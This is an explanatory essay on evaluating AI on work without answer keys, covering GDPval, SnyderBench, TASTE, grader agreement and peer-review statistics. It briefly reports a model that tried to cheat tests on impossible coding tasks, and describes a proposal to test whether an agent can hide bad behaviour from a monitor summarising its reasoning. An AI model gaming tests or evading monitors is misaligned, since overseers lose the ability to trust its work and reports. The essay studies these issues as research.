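# Measuring AI Capability on Tasks With No Answer Key

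## Work that has no answer key, and why it matters for safety

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do. Most of its familiar results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with recorded correct answers. But there is no answer key for much skilled work, such as deciding which question a laboratory should study next, how a company should respond to a rival, or what a government should do about a drought. To measure how well an AI does such work, evaluators use panels of experts, written scoring criteria, forecasts, and results that arrive months or years later, all of which have faults.

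A small trial from December 2025 shows the difficulty. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had an AI generate forty proposals for AI safety research and picked the two they liked best. One was to look for ways to format a model's step-by-step reasoning so that the written steps better reflect what produced the answer. The other was to test whether an AI agent can hide bad behaviour from a second model that summarises the agent's reasoning for human overseers. The team entered both in the first selection round for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, without saying an AI wrote them, and they competed against proposals from full-time researchers. The proposal on reasoning ranked last, and the proposal on summaries ranked 37th of 74. No reviewer noticed that an AI had written either one.

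The ranking records what reviewers thought of two short texts. It does not show which plan was better, because that depended on months of experiments that had not yet been run. Three researchers had just chosen the last-ranked plan out of forty. Baig and colleagues call the trial anecdotal. They take the result partly as a sign that reviewers can tell little from a short reading, and partly as a sign that AI can produce good proposals.

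### What an answer key does

An ordinary benchmark consists of a dataset, an answer key and grading (Marro, Yu and colleagues, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, 2026). The answer key is either a record of correct answers or a test that an evaluator can run immediately to mark the work. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, uses tests. One of its problems, reproduced in Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2, the function should return "true" with a threshold of 0.3, since 3.9 and 4.0 are only 0.1 apart, and "false" with a threshold of 0.05. The problem comes with seven such cases, and a computer runs the model's code on all of them. The overall score, pass@k, is the share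 of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every case. For example, a model that solves five problems out of ten, with three attempts at each, has a pass@3 of 50 percent.

When a task has an answer key or a set of test cases, evaluators decide once what counts as correct, before they test any model. Marking then takes almost no effort, and two laboratories that mark the same answers get the same score. Code can pass seven test cases and fail an eighth, but anyone can narrow that gap by writing more cases. Some tasks are only partly this easy to check. Wei gives an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: if the request is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of the famous ones helps the checker but still leaves some work. Evaluators call a task verifiable when they can check its result soon and with little effort.

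### Four reasons a key may be missing

People who work on AI often sort tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify". *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is like sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Hard-to-verify tasks differ from one another, and the right substitute for an answer key depends on why the key is missing.

Some tasks have answers that become known only later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the episode as an example of unreliable scientific judgment. A panel grading physics proposals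 in 1880 would have judged them against a false belief. For work of this kind, evaluators can ask a model for forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. They can also run a backtest, in which the model faces an old question whose outcome the evaluators know and the model does not.

A summary of a long book can be checked immediately, and someone who knew the book could quickly say whether the summary was fair. But as Huyen points out, the checker may have to read the book first. Marro and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics, where confirming that a fifty-page proof is valid throughout may be infeasible, while checking one alleged mistake in it is often manageable. A rubric can make checking easier by breaking the judgment into small points, an AI grader can get through the book in seconds, and rival models can look for errors small enough for a person to confirm.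 A commenter on the LessWrong post expects AI to take over this kind of work, which is merely laborious to verify, much sooner than the other kinds. That seems plausible, since checks of this sort can be obtained with money and computing power.

Other work has a visible result but no answer key, because judging the result requires a comparison with an alternative that nobody tried. An online shop that installs a new recommendation system may see its sales rise, but Huyen notes that a promotional campaign or a new product can raise them too. The shop can measure the system's effect with an A/B test, which gives the new system to one random group of customers and the old system to another. A government that adopts one policy for a whole country has no comparison group, so evaluators of policy advice rely on expert review, similar cases elsewhere and forecasts of what each option would bring.

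People may also disagree about what a good answer is. Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals, and at first one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs. The transcripts show that in 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can resolve both kinds of disagreement. In 21 percent the two gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment would resolve. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Some disagreements that look like differences in standards are therefore about facts that later evidence could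 settle. Where standards do differ, the usual method is to have several experts compare finished pieces of work side by side, and to report how far they agree.

A single task can have all of these problems, as the two plans from December 2025 did. Their results were months away. A fellowship project takes one or two researchers about four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month. A fellowship that rejects a plan does not learn what it would have found. The people choosing also had different ideas of what good research is.

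### Reliability and validity

Any substitute for an answer key can fail as a measure in two separate ways, by being unreliable or by being invalid. Reliability is how consistent the results are across different raters, sets of questions or days. Validity is how well the results reflect the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

Suppose an evaluator scores research plans from 1 to 5 by word count, with 5 for the longest. Anyone who repeats the count gets the same score, so the measure is perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of research quality. Now suppose five experts read a plan that deserves a 4 and score it 2, 5, 4, 5 and 4. Each score is unreliable on its own, but the experts are judging quality, and their average is exactly 4. Adding more experts would make the average more reliable, while adding more people to count words would not help because they would all get the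 same scores.

A grader can end up rewarding word count. Huyen reports an experiment in which two AI graders preferred longer answers with factual errors to shorter correct ones. In another experiment, adding worked examples to the instructions raised the consistency of a GPT-4 grader from 65 to 77.5 percent, but the experimenters warned that the grader might just be making the same mistakes more consistently. Human experts can also agree on something false, as physicists did in 1880 about the aether.

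### Why dangerous capability may lie here

Several AI developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards. One ability these policies cover is automating AI research, much of which requires judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to the same post, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Progress from intern to researcher therefore depends largely on research judgment, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. If a model could choose the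 problems as well as work on them, AI development could speed up with very few people involved in its decisions.

Planning a long campaign, whether to sway an election or to break into a power company's network, similarly depends on judgment. The planner has to pick targets, decide when to wait, and drop approaches that are failing. A test with an answer key can establish that a model finds a flaw in software, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could combine many such steps into a campaign that works.

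A lack of judgment is also dangerous if nobody notices it. Bowkis and colleagues examine a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe, which is to have AI agents do more and more of the safety research. The research would be combined into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be pursuing a hidden objective. Making that estimate involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", such as deciding which lines of research deserve resources. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Training on human approval makes matters worse, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Ten papers might all suggest that the next model is safe but rest on the same wrong assumption. In physics, later experiments tend to expose such errors, but in AI safety research they might be discovered only after developers had released an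 unsafe model.

Bowkis and colleagues add that research on making AI more capable suffers less from this problem. Researchers train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust and try again, so the feedback is quick. If this is right, AI could speed up capability research well before anyone has good grounds to rely on it for safety research.

### How checkable scores can mislead

Evaluators have plenty of scores on verifiable tasks, but inferring judgment from them is difficult because of how models become good at those tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires something the program can score. Wei's "verifier's law" starts from the premise that being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to build a training environment. A news summary, Newsroom America's *METR's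 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), credits such training with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Checkable scores may overstate a model's judgment, because developers can train most effectively on the sort of task that benchmarks contain. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about other work. Direct tests support this argument. Baig and colleagues gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, scored near chance. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60 percent, against an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's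 score is uncertain by about ten points either way. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, also found that models were weaker on judgment than on coding.

Real workplaces may show a similar gap. METR's best-known measure is how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of that length extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, and they compare an extrapolation with company data on messier work, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

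Scores on checkable tasks can also mislead because a model may satisfy the checker without doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

Benchmarks with answer keys may understate what models can do. Models train on enormous amounts of writing by skilled people and on human ratings of essays and advice, and they may learn abilities there, such as persuasion, that no benchmark with a key would measure. Scores can also start so high that there is little room to measure later improvement. Marro and colleagues note that Grok-3 scored 93.3 percent on a new set of competition problems as soon as the set appeared. And when grading is pass or fail, a model scores zero the whole time its experimental designs are improving from hopeless to nearly usable, so it seems to acquire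 the skill suddenly when they finally pass.

Even a direct test of judgment can underestimate a model's ability. On the 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was given more room to reason. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 affected pairs by 17 points. Some of the apparent lack of judgment was therefore due to elicitation, meaning the effort and prompting an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best work.

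An important question is whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgment. Optimists expect that training on more and more kinds of tasks will produce general ability, and they can point out that models already write well even though no program can mark an essay. Bowkis and colleagues reply that training on human feedback explains this success, because people judge writing reliably. They argue that the same method won't work where human judgment is flawed. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers argued that if gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark transferred very well, models would probably already be much stronger in general. He or she added that research taste may generalise more in future.

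The evidence for overstatement is currently better because it includes direct tests, while the case for understatement is mostly argument. The two errors have different consequences, however. An evaluator who overrates a model's judgment may demand safeguards it does not need or let it do research that it will do badly, while one who underrates it may let a dangerous model through without safeguards. More scores on checkable tasks will not settle which mistake evaluators are making because, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, directly measuring how a skill carries over to a task requires a way to evaluate performance on that task.

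## Experts comparing finished work side by side

One way to evaluate work that has no answer key is to have a skilled person do the same task as the AI, then ask other skilled people which result they prefer. This is called a pairwise comparison, and it is easier for judges than scoring. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a brief deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5 because one marks more harshly, but still agree that it is better than another brief. In a blind panel, the judges do not know who or what produced each piece, so their opinion of AI is less likely to affect the result.

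The best-known panel of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to the US economy.

### Running a blind panel

The first step is to choose and write the tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. From each sector, it selected the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mainly on computers. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and order clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and calls for a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. An average of five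 reviewers then checked that the task resembled the real job and that another member of the occupation could complete it with the material supplied. If a request were vague, two people could interpret it differently, and the verdict would depend on whose interpretation the grader shared.

The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five from each occupation, and the human grading covers this open subset. The professionals estimated that these tasks took an average of 404 minutes each, or nearly seven hours.

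The evaluator then needs a human deliverable to compare with the model's. In GDPval, the person who wrote the task also produced it. This makes it a strong baseline, because the writer knows exactly what the request meant. But it is one attempt by one person, and another accountant or nurse might have done noticeably better or worse.

Hiding the origin of each file is difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but did not alter the content, so some clues remained. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Editing out these habits would have changed the work being judged. A panel could measure the effect of these clues by asking graders to guess which file came from a model, then checking whether those who guessed correctly voted differently.

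The graders came from the same occupation as the task. They read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and wrote a justification. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the question. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine judgments per task and 1,980 in total.

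Experts who judged the same file agreed 71 percent of the time, counting cases where only one of them recorded a tie as half an agreement. Two people choosing sides by coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time. One expert's verdict on one file is therefore informative but far from decisive.

### From preferences to a score

GDPval graders rate the model's file as better than, as good as, or worse than the human's, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Suppose a model has 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses in 100 comparisons. Its win rate is 30 percent, its rate of wins or ties is 50 percent, and its score is 40 percent if a tie counts as half a win. All three are legitimate summaries. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the GDPval results, notes that the public leaderboard gives both the win rate and the rate of wins or ties.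 Comparing one model's win rate with another's rate of wins or ties is misleading.

A simple rate is enough when every model faces the same human opponent. When evaluators compare many models with one another, some pairs may never meet, and a model that has faced only weak opponents will have a flattering record. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor i a positive strength s_i and supposes that

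P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If one model wins 60 percent of its comparisons with another, its strength is 1.5 times the other's, because its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing is 0.6/0.4. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the chances of winning unchanged. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

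Evaluators often convert the strengths to Elo points, the scale used in chess. The gap in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength ratio. A 60 percent win rate means a strength ratio of 1.5, whose logarithm is about 0.176, so the gap is about 70 points. Evaluators can also use the strengths to predict results for pairs that were never compared directly. If A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69 percent of their comparisons.

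The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number describes each competitor, whatever the opponent or task. Real preferences can violate this assumption. For example, a grader who cares most about accuracy might rank three reports A, B, C. A second grader, who wants a clear recommendation, might rank them B, C, A, and a third, who wants brevity, might rank them C, A, B. Two of the three graders then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry can only give all three reports the same strength and predict a 50 percent result in every pairing, although each pairing came out two to one.

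Which model is stronger can also depend on the task. In the 2025 GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-5 on slides and spreadsheets, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. Either model could come out ahead overall if the evaluator changed the mix of tasks, even if the graders' votes stayed the same.

The basic model also does not account for ties, which evaluators usually count as half a win or handle with an extended formula. And it treats each verdict as independent evidence, but an evaluator learns less from nine judgments of one task than from one judgment of each of nine tasks. Even with 100 independent comparisons, an observed win rate of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 70 percent, or an Elo gap of roughly zero to 145 points.

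### What GDPval has found

In the first round of grading, in 2025, experts rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the human's, the highest share of any model. Patwardhan and colleagues give lower win rates for OpenAI's own models in their cost analysis: 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, 29.1 for o4-mini, 35.2 for o3 and 39.0 for GPT-5. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

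These figures are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's work beat or tied the professional's in 84.9 percent of comparisons, against 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rise since 2025 is much too large to be noise from the sampling of tasks. But GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to about four tasks in 220, which would be too small to establish that it is the better model.

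Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw that models might surpass the human files and suggested replacing these with work from increasingly strong models. Comparisons between models have since become common. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of the next generation, gave Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA instead of a percentage against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 1,493.7. Under the standard formula, this 254-point gap means that graders would prefer Sol's file about 81 percent of the time. On a later version of the same test, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full second at 1,857. With a nine-point lead, Opus would win about 51 comparisons in 100. These ratings rank models against one another, but they could show how a model compares with a professional only if human work were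 rated in the same pool.

A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model can carry out office work that somebody else has defined, but little evidence that it can judge what to work on. Each task supplies the full context and requires one finished product, and graders considered 89 percent of the tasks well specified. As OpenAI points out, a real lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write, and GDPval begins after that decision. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

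### SnyderBench: designs and questions

A panel can test that choice by asking about it separately. Hall and Myers (2026) did this in November 2026 for one branch of political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The advisor is James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who taught Hall and often wrote papers with him. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then made 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, with an important question and a credible way to answer it, which produced over 260 usable proposals in total.

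Graders saw each proposal beside a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The graders included AI models and PhD candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose partly because they did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

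Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but from January 2026, almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's published designs. 杨 (2026) reports a 93 percent win rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Early models tended to propose comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak evidence because the two groups differ in many other ways. The newer models' designs used natural experiments, in which some accident divides similar cases almost at random, such as comparing districts where a party barely won with districts where it barely lost.

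The research questions did not improve in the same way. According to 杨, no OpenAI model won half of its comparisons on them, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat the human baseline. The model that won nearly all its comparisons on study design still lost to Snyder on the choice of research question.

Hall and Myers are unsure how to explain this, because their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that the models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, that measuring the quality of a research question in such a field may not be meaningful, or that people may value a question partly because a human came up with it. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with blind grading, since graders would first have to detect the human author from a short summary.

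The overall result can be meaningful even when agreement between graders is low. Suppose each grader independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing Snyder's question in any pair. Two graders would agree on a given pair 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely more than the 50 percent expected from random choices, yet the preference for Snyder would be clear over hundreds of pairs. The votes could then support a claim that his questions are better on average, but they would be nearly useless for identifying a model's best idea. However, the panel included AI graders, which may share a preference that experienced political scientists would reject.

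Using Snyder's published work as the comparison affects both results. His questions come from the most cited papers of a long career and were compared with every usable proposal from each model, good or bad, which is a severe test of the models' questions. The comparison of designs probably favors the models, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and a proposal written in 2026 can use methods developed since. Snyder also had to use data that existed, whereas a proposal can look convincing even if it depends on records that nobody kept. Hall and Myers would like to compare the models' proposals with ideas that Snyder has not yet published, which would be fairer for both questions and designs.

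### What a win shows

A win shows that graders preferred one file to another person's in the time they had, not that the file was correct. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a set of 50 simulated tax assignments from Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. In one, a client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

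Everything in that answer is true, and a grader could easily prefer it to a clumsier one that included the deadline. To notice the omission, the grader would have to know the rule and think to apply it to a date Anna had not asked about. GDPval's graders spent 109 minutes on a first comparison, about a quarter of the time the original task took. That was long enough to read closely and check some figures, but not to redo the work.

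A win rate treats all errors alike, though some matter far more than others. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common verdict was that the file was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23 percent, the new grader thought the model's file was better. The second group did not review the files that had won. A file with a dangerous error can still win if the grader misses the error or if the human's file is worse in some more visible way, so the proportion of GPT-5's work that was unsafe to use remains unknown.

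Claude Opus 4.1 owed part of its lead in 2025 to formatting and slide layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported from the paper's charts that the model's win rate was 48 percent on PowerPoint files and 14 percent on plain text. The plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole gap. A separate experiment with GPT-5 gives cleaner evidence. Over half of the model's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate rose by five points.

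Whether such a gain is real depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Graders are right to mark down slides that run off the page, since a consultant who delivered them would have done the job badly. But if the question is how well a model can plan or reason, those five points are misleading. The evaluator could convert every deliverable to plain text before grading, or ask about different qualities separately, as Hall and Myers did. With a single vote on their proposals, graders might have overlooked ordinary questions because the designs were excellent.

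A win also does not mean that the work is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although they included the two strongest models on its general index of capability. This is compatible with high GDPval scores, because one file can beat another even when neither would be acceptable to an employer. Beating the human file also does not show how much better the work could be, since a team with a month to spend would usually produce something better than one professional did in seven hours.

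The graders' expertise also limits what a panel can detect. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, the differences get subtler and the votes get noisier. SnyderBench had this problem from the start, since PhD candidates were judging a leading scholar's sense of what matters. Choosing graders who did not know Snyder's papers protected the blinding, but it may have excluded people with more experience of the field, who might have judged the questions better. If two models both work above the graders' level, a panel may report a tie when one is much better.

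Using better graders for longer would help with many of these problems, but it would be expensive. At an hour each, GDPval's 1,980 judgments of a single model would take one person about a working year. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first review costs $86, so grading a model would cost around $170,000 if every review took as long as the first. The true cost could be higher, because the estimate uses median wages and the graders were unusually experienced, or lower, because graders get faster on questions they have seen before. OpenAI built an AI grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human experts.

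People who use the models also have to spend time checking the output. GPT-5 produced its GDPval files about 90 times faster than the professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the total time for a professional who tries the model once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's file is not good enough. At GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, the average task would take about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. With GPT-4o, the professional would have finished sooner without the model.

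## How far experts agree, and tests built on their agreement

A panel's verdict deserves more trust if a second panel would have reached the same one. GDPval's experts agreed 71 percent of the time, while SnyderBench's human graders did not consistently agree about research questions. Evaluators can use agreement rates to estimate how noisy a set of judgments is, as well as its ceiling, the highest score a perfect judge could expect when some labels are wrong.

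The ceiling matters most for tests that use expert judgments as the answer key. Two such tests come from AI safety research. TASTE is the set of 92 pairs of research proposals on which Fable 5 scored 60 percent. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a collection of expert-rated arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgment, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject 90 percent of papers at random. They will both reject the same 81 percent of papers and both accept the same 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent.

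Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned accepts and rejects at random but in the same proportions. The two careless reviewers have a kappa of 0, and raters who always agree have a kappa of 1. In a pairwise comparison, where chance agreement is 50 percent, 77 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54.

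When raters score on a scale, their scores rarely match exactly, so evaluators usually report a correlation instead of the rate of exact agreement. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when one rater's scores rise in a straight line with the other's, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. If one reviewer always scores proposals two points lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. The two-point gap is harmless if the scores are only used to rank proposals, but it matters if a proposal needs a 4 to get funding.

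### Two committees reading the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26 percent) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

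*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203, or 23 percent, so raw agreement was 77 percent. But each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, so random decisions at the same rates would have agreed 65 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.34, whereas the same raw agreement in a pairwise comparison gives 0.54.

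The committees agreed mostly on what to reject. Both turned down 462 papers, and authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the first reviews, which also count as agreement in the analysis. Both committees accepted only 99 papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and 3 papers were on both lists. Raw agreement on that choice was about 95 percent, because nearly every paper was on neither list, but kappa was about 0.08.

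Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the review scores of 414 accepted papers and how often they had been cited. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. The reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best ones. However, citations are an imperfect proxy for quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

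Some of the disagreement came from borderline papers rather than from error. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had led the two committees about papers on which the committees' decisions differed. In 48 percent of the responses, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right.

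### Averaging several raters

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much an evaluator gains by averaging several raters. If r is the correlation between two individual raters, the formula gives the expected correlation between the average of k raters and the average of another k:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two raters' scores correlate at r = 0.5, the average scores of two separate groups of three raters should correlate at 0.75. The correlation should be 0.83 for groups of five and 0.91 for groups of ten, with each extra rater per group raising it by less than the one before.

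In the 2014 data, the formula predicted more agreement than there was. Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, an offset for how harsh the reviewer was, and a remainder for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With the offset removed, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the remainder 1.27, so the scores of two individual reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so the formula predicts a correlation of at least 0.75 between the two committees' average scores, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

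The formula may have failed here because it assumes that raters err independently. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, and if discussion moved them in the same direction, they would have agreed more with each other than with reviewers on other committees. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. Applied in reverse to the correlation of 0.55 between committees of three, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between individual reviewers from different committees. At that level, a conference would need about 22 independent reviewers per paper to raise the correlation between committees to 0.9.

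### What a perfect judge would score

Suppose two raters each choose the better of two proposals, and each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree on 77 percent of pairs, then p, the chance that each rater is right, is about 0.87. A judge who was always right would match one rater's labels on only about 87 percent of pairs, because the rater would be wrong on the other 13 percent.

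The same reasoning corrects a model's score. If the model is truly right with probability q, it matches the rater's label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed score = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If a rater's true accuracy, p, is 0.87, a model with an observed score of 60 percent has a true accuracy of about 64 percent. The correction raises the rater's score more, from 77 to 87 percent, so the gap between model and rater widens from 17 points to 23.

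These formulas assume that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, that the raters are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent, but none of these assumptions holds in real data.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, and this affects the highest score a judge can reach. If every rater got 54 percent of pairs right and guessed at random on the other 46 percent, two raters would agree on 77 percent of pairs. Each rater would also be right 77 percent of the time, so a perfect judge would match a rater's answers on only 77 percent of pairs. As long as raters are equally accurate, make independent errors and never do worse than chance, the highest possible score is between 77 and 87 percent, depending on how unevenly difficulty is spread across pairs.

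The raters may also differ in skill. If the person who supplied the labels was right 95 percent of the time and the person checking them 80 percent, they would again agree on 77 percent of pairs. The ceiling would then be 95 percent, and a score of 60 percent would mean a true accuracy of about 61 percent.

Shared mistakes do the most damage because they look like agreement. Suppose every rater makes the same mistake on a tenth of the pairs. The raters could still agree on 77 percent of all pairs, but each would be right on only 76 percent. Scored against the raters' choices, a perfect judge would get 76 percent, while a model that shared their mistake and was otherwise perfect would get 86 percent.

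### When expert judgment deserves trust

Whether experts are likely to share mistakes depends partly on how they learned. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert needs to have learned those cues through long practice with clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

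Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on roughly two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than random guessing, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules such as assuming a recent trend would continue. Experts who explained most events through one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

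Judging research proposals falls in between. Researchers who have run several projects have learned which experiments take three times as long as planned, so their agreement about feasibility deserves some trust. Their agreement about which project will matter most for the safety of future AI deserves less, because almost nobody has had feedback on such judgments.

### TASTE

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have prompted each proposal, discarded questions that were vague or gave away the researcher's idea, and added some of their own. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI graders, narrowed the 80 to three. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals.

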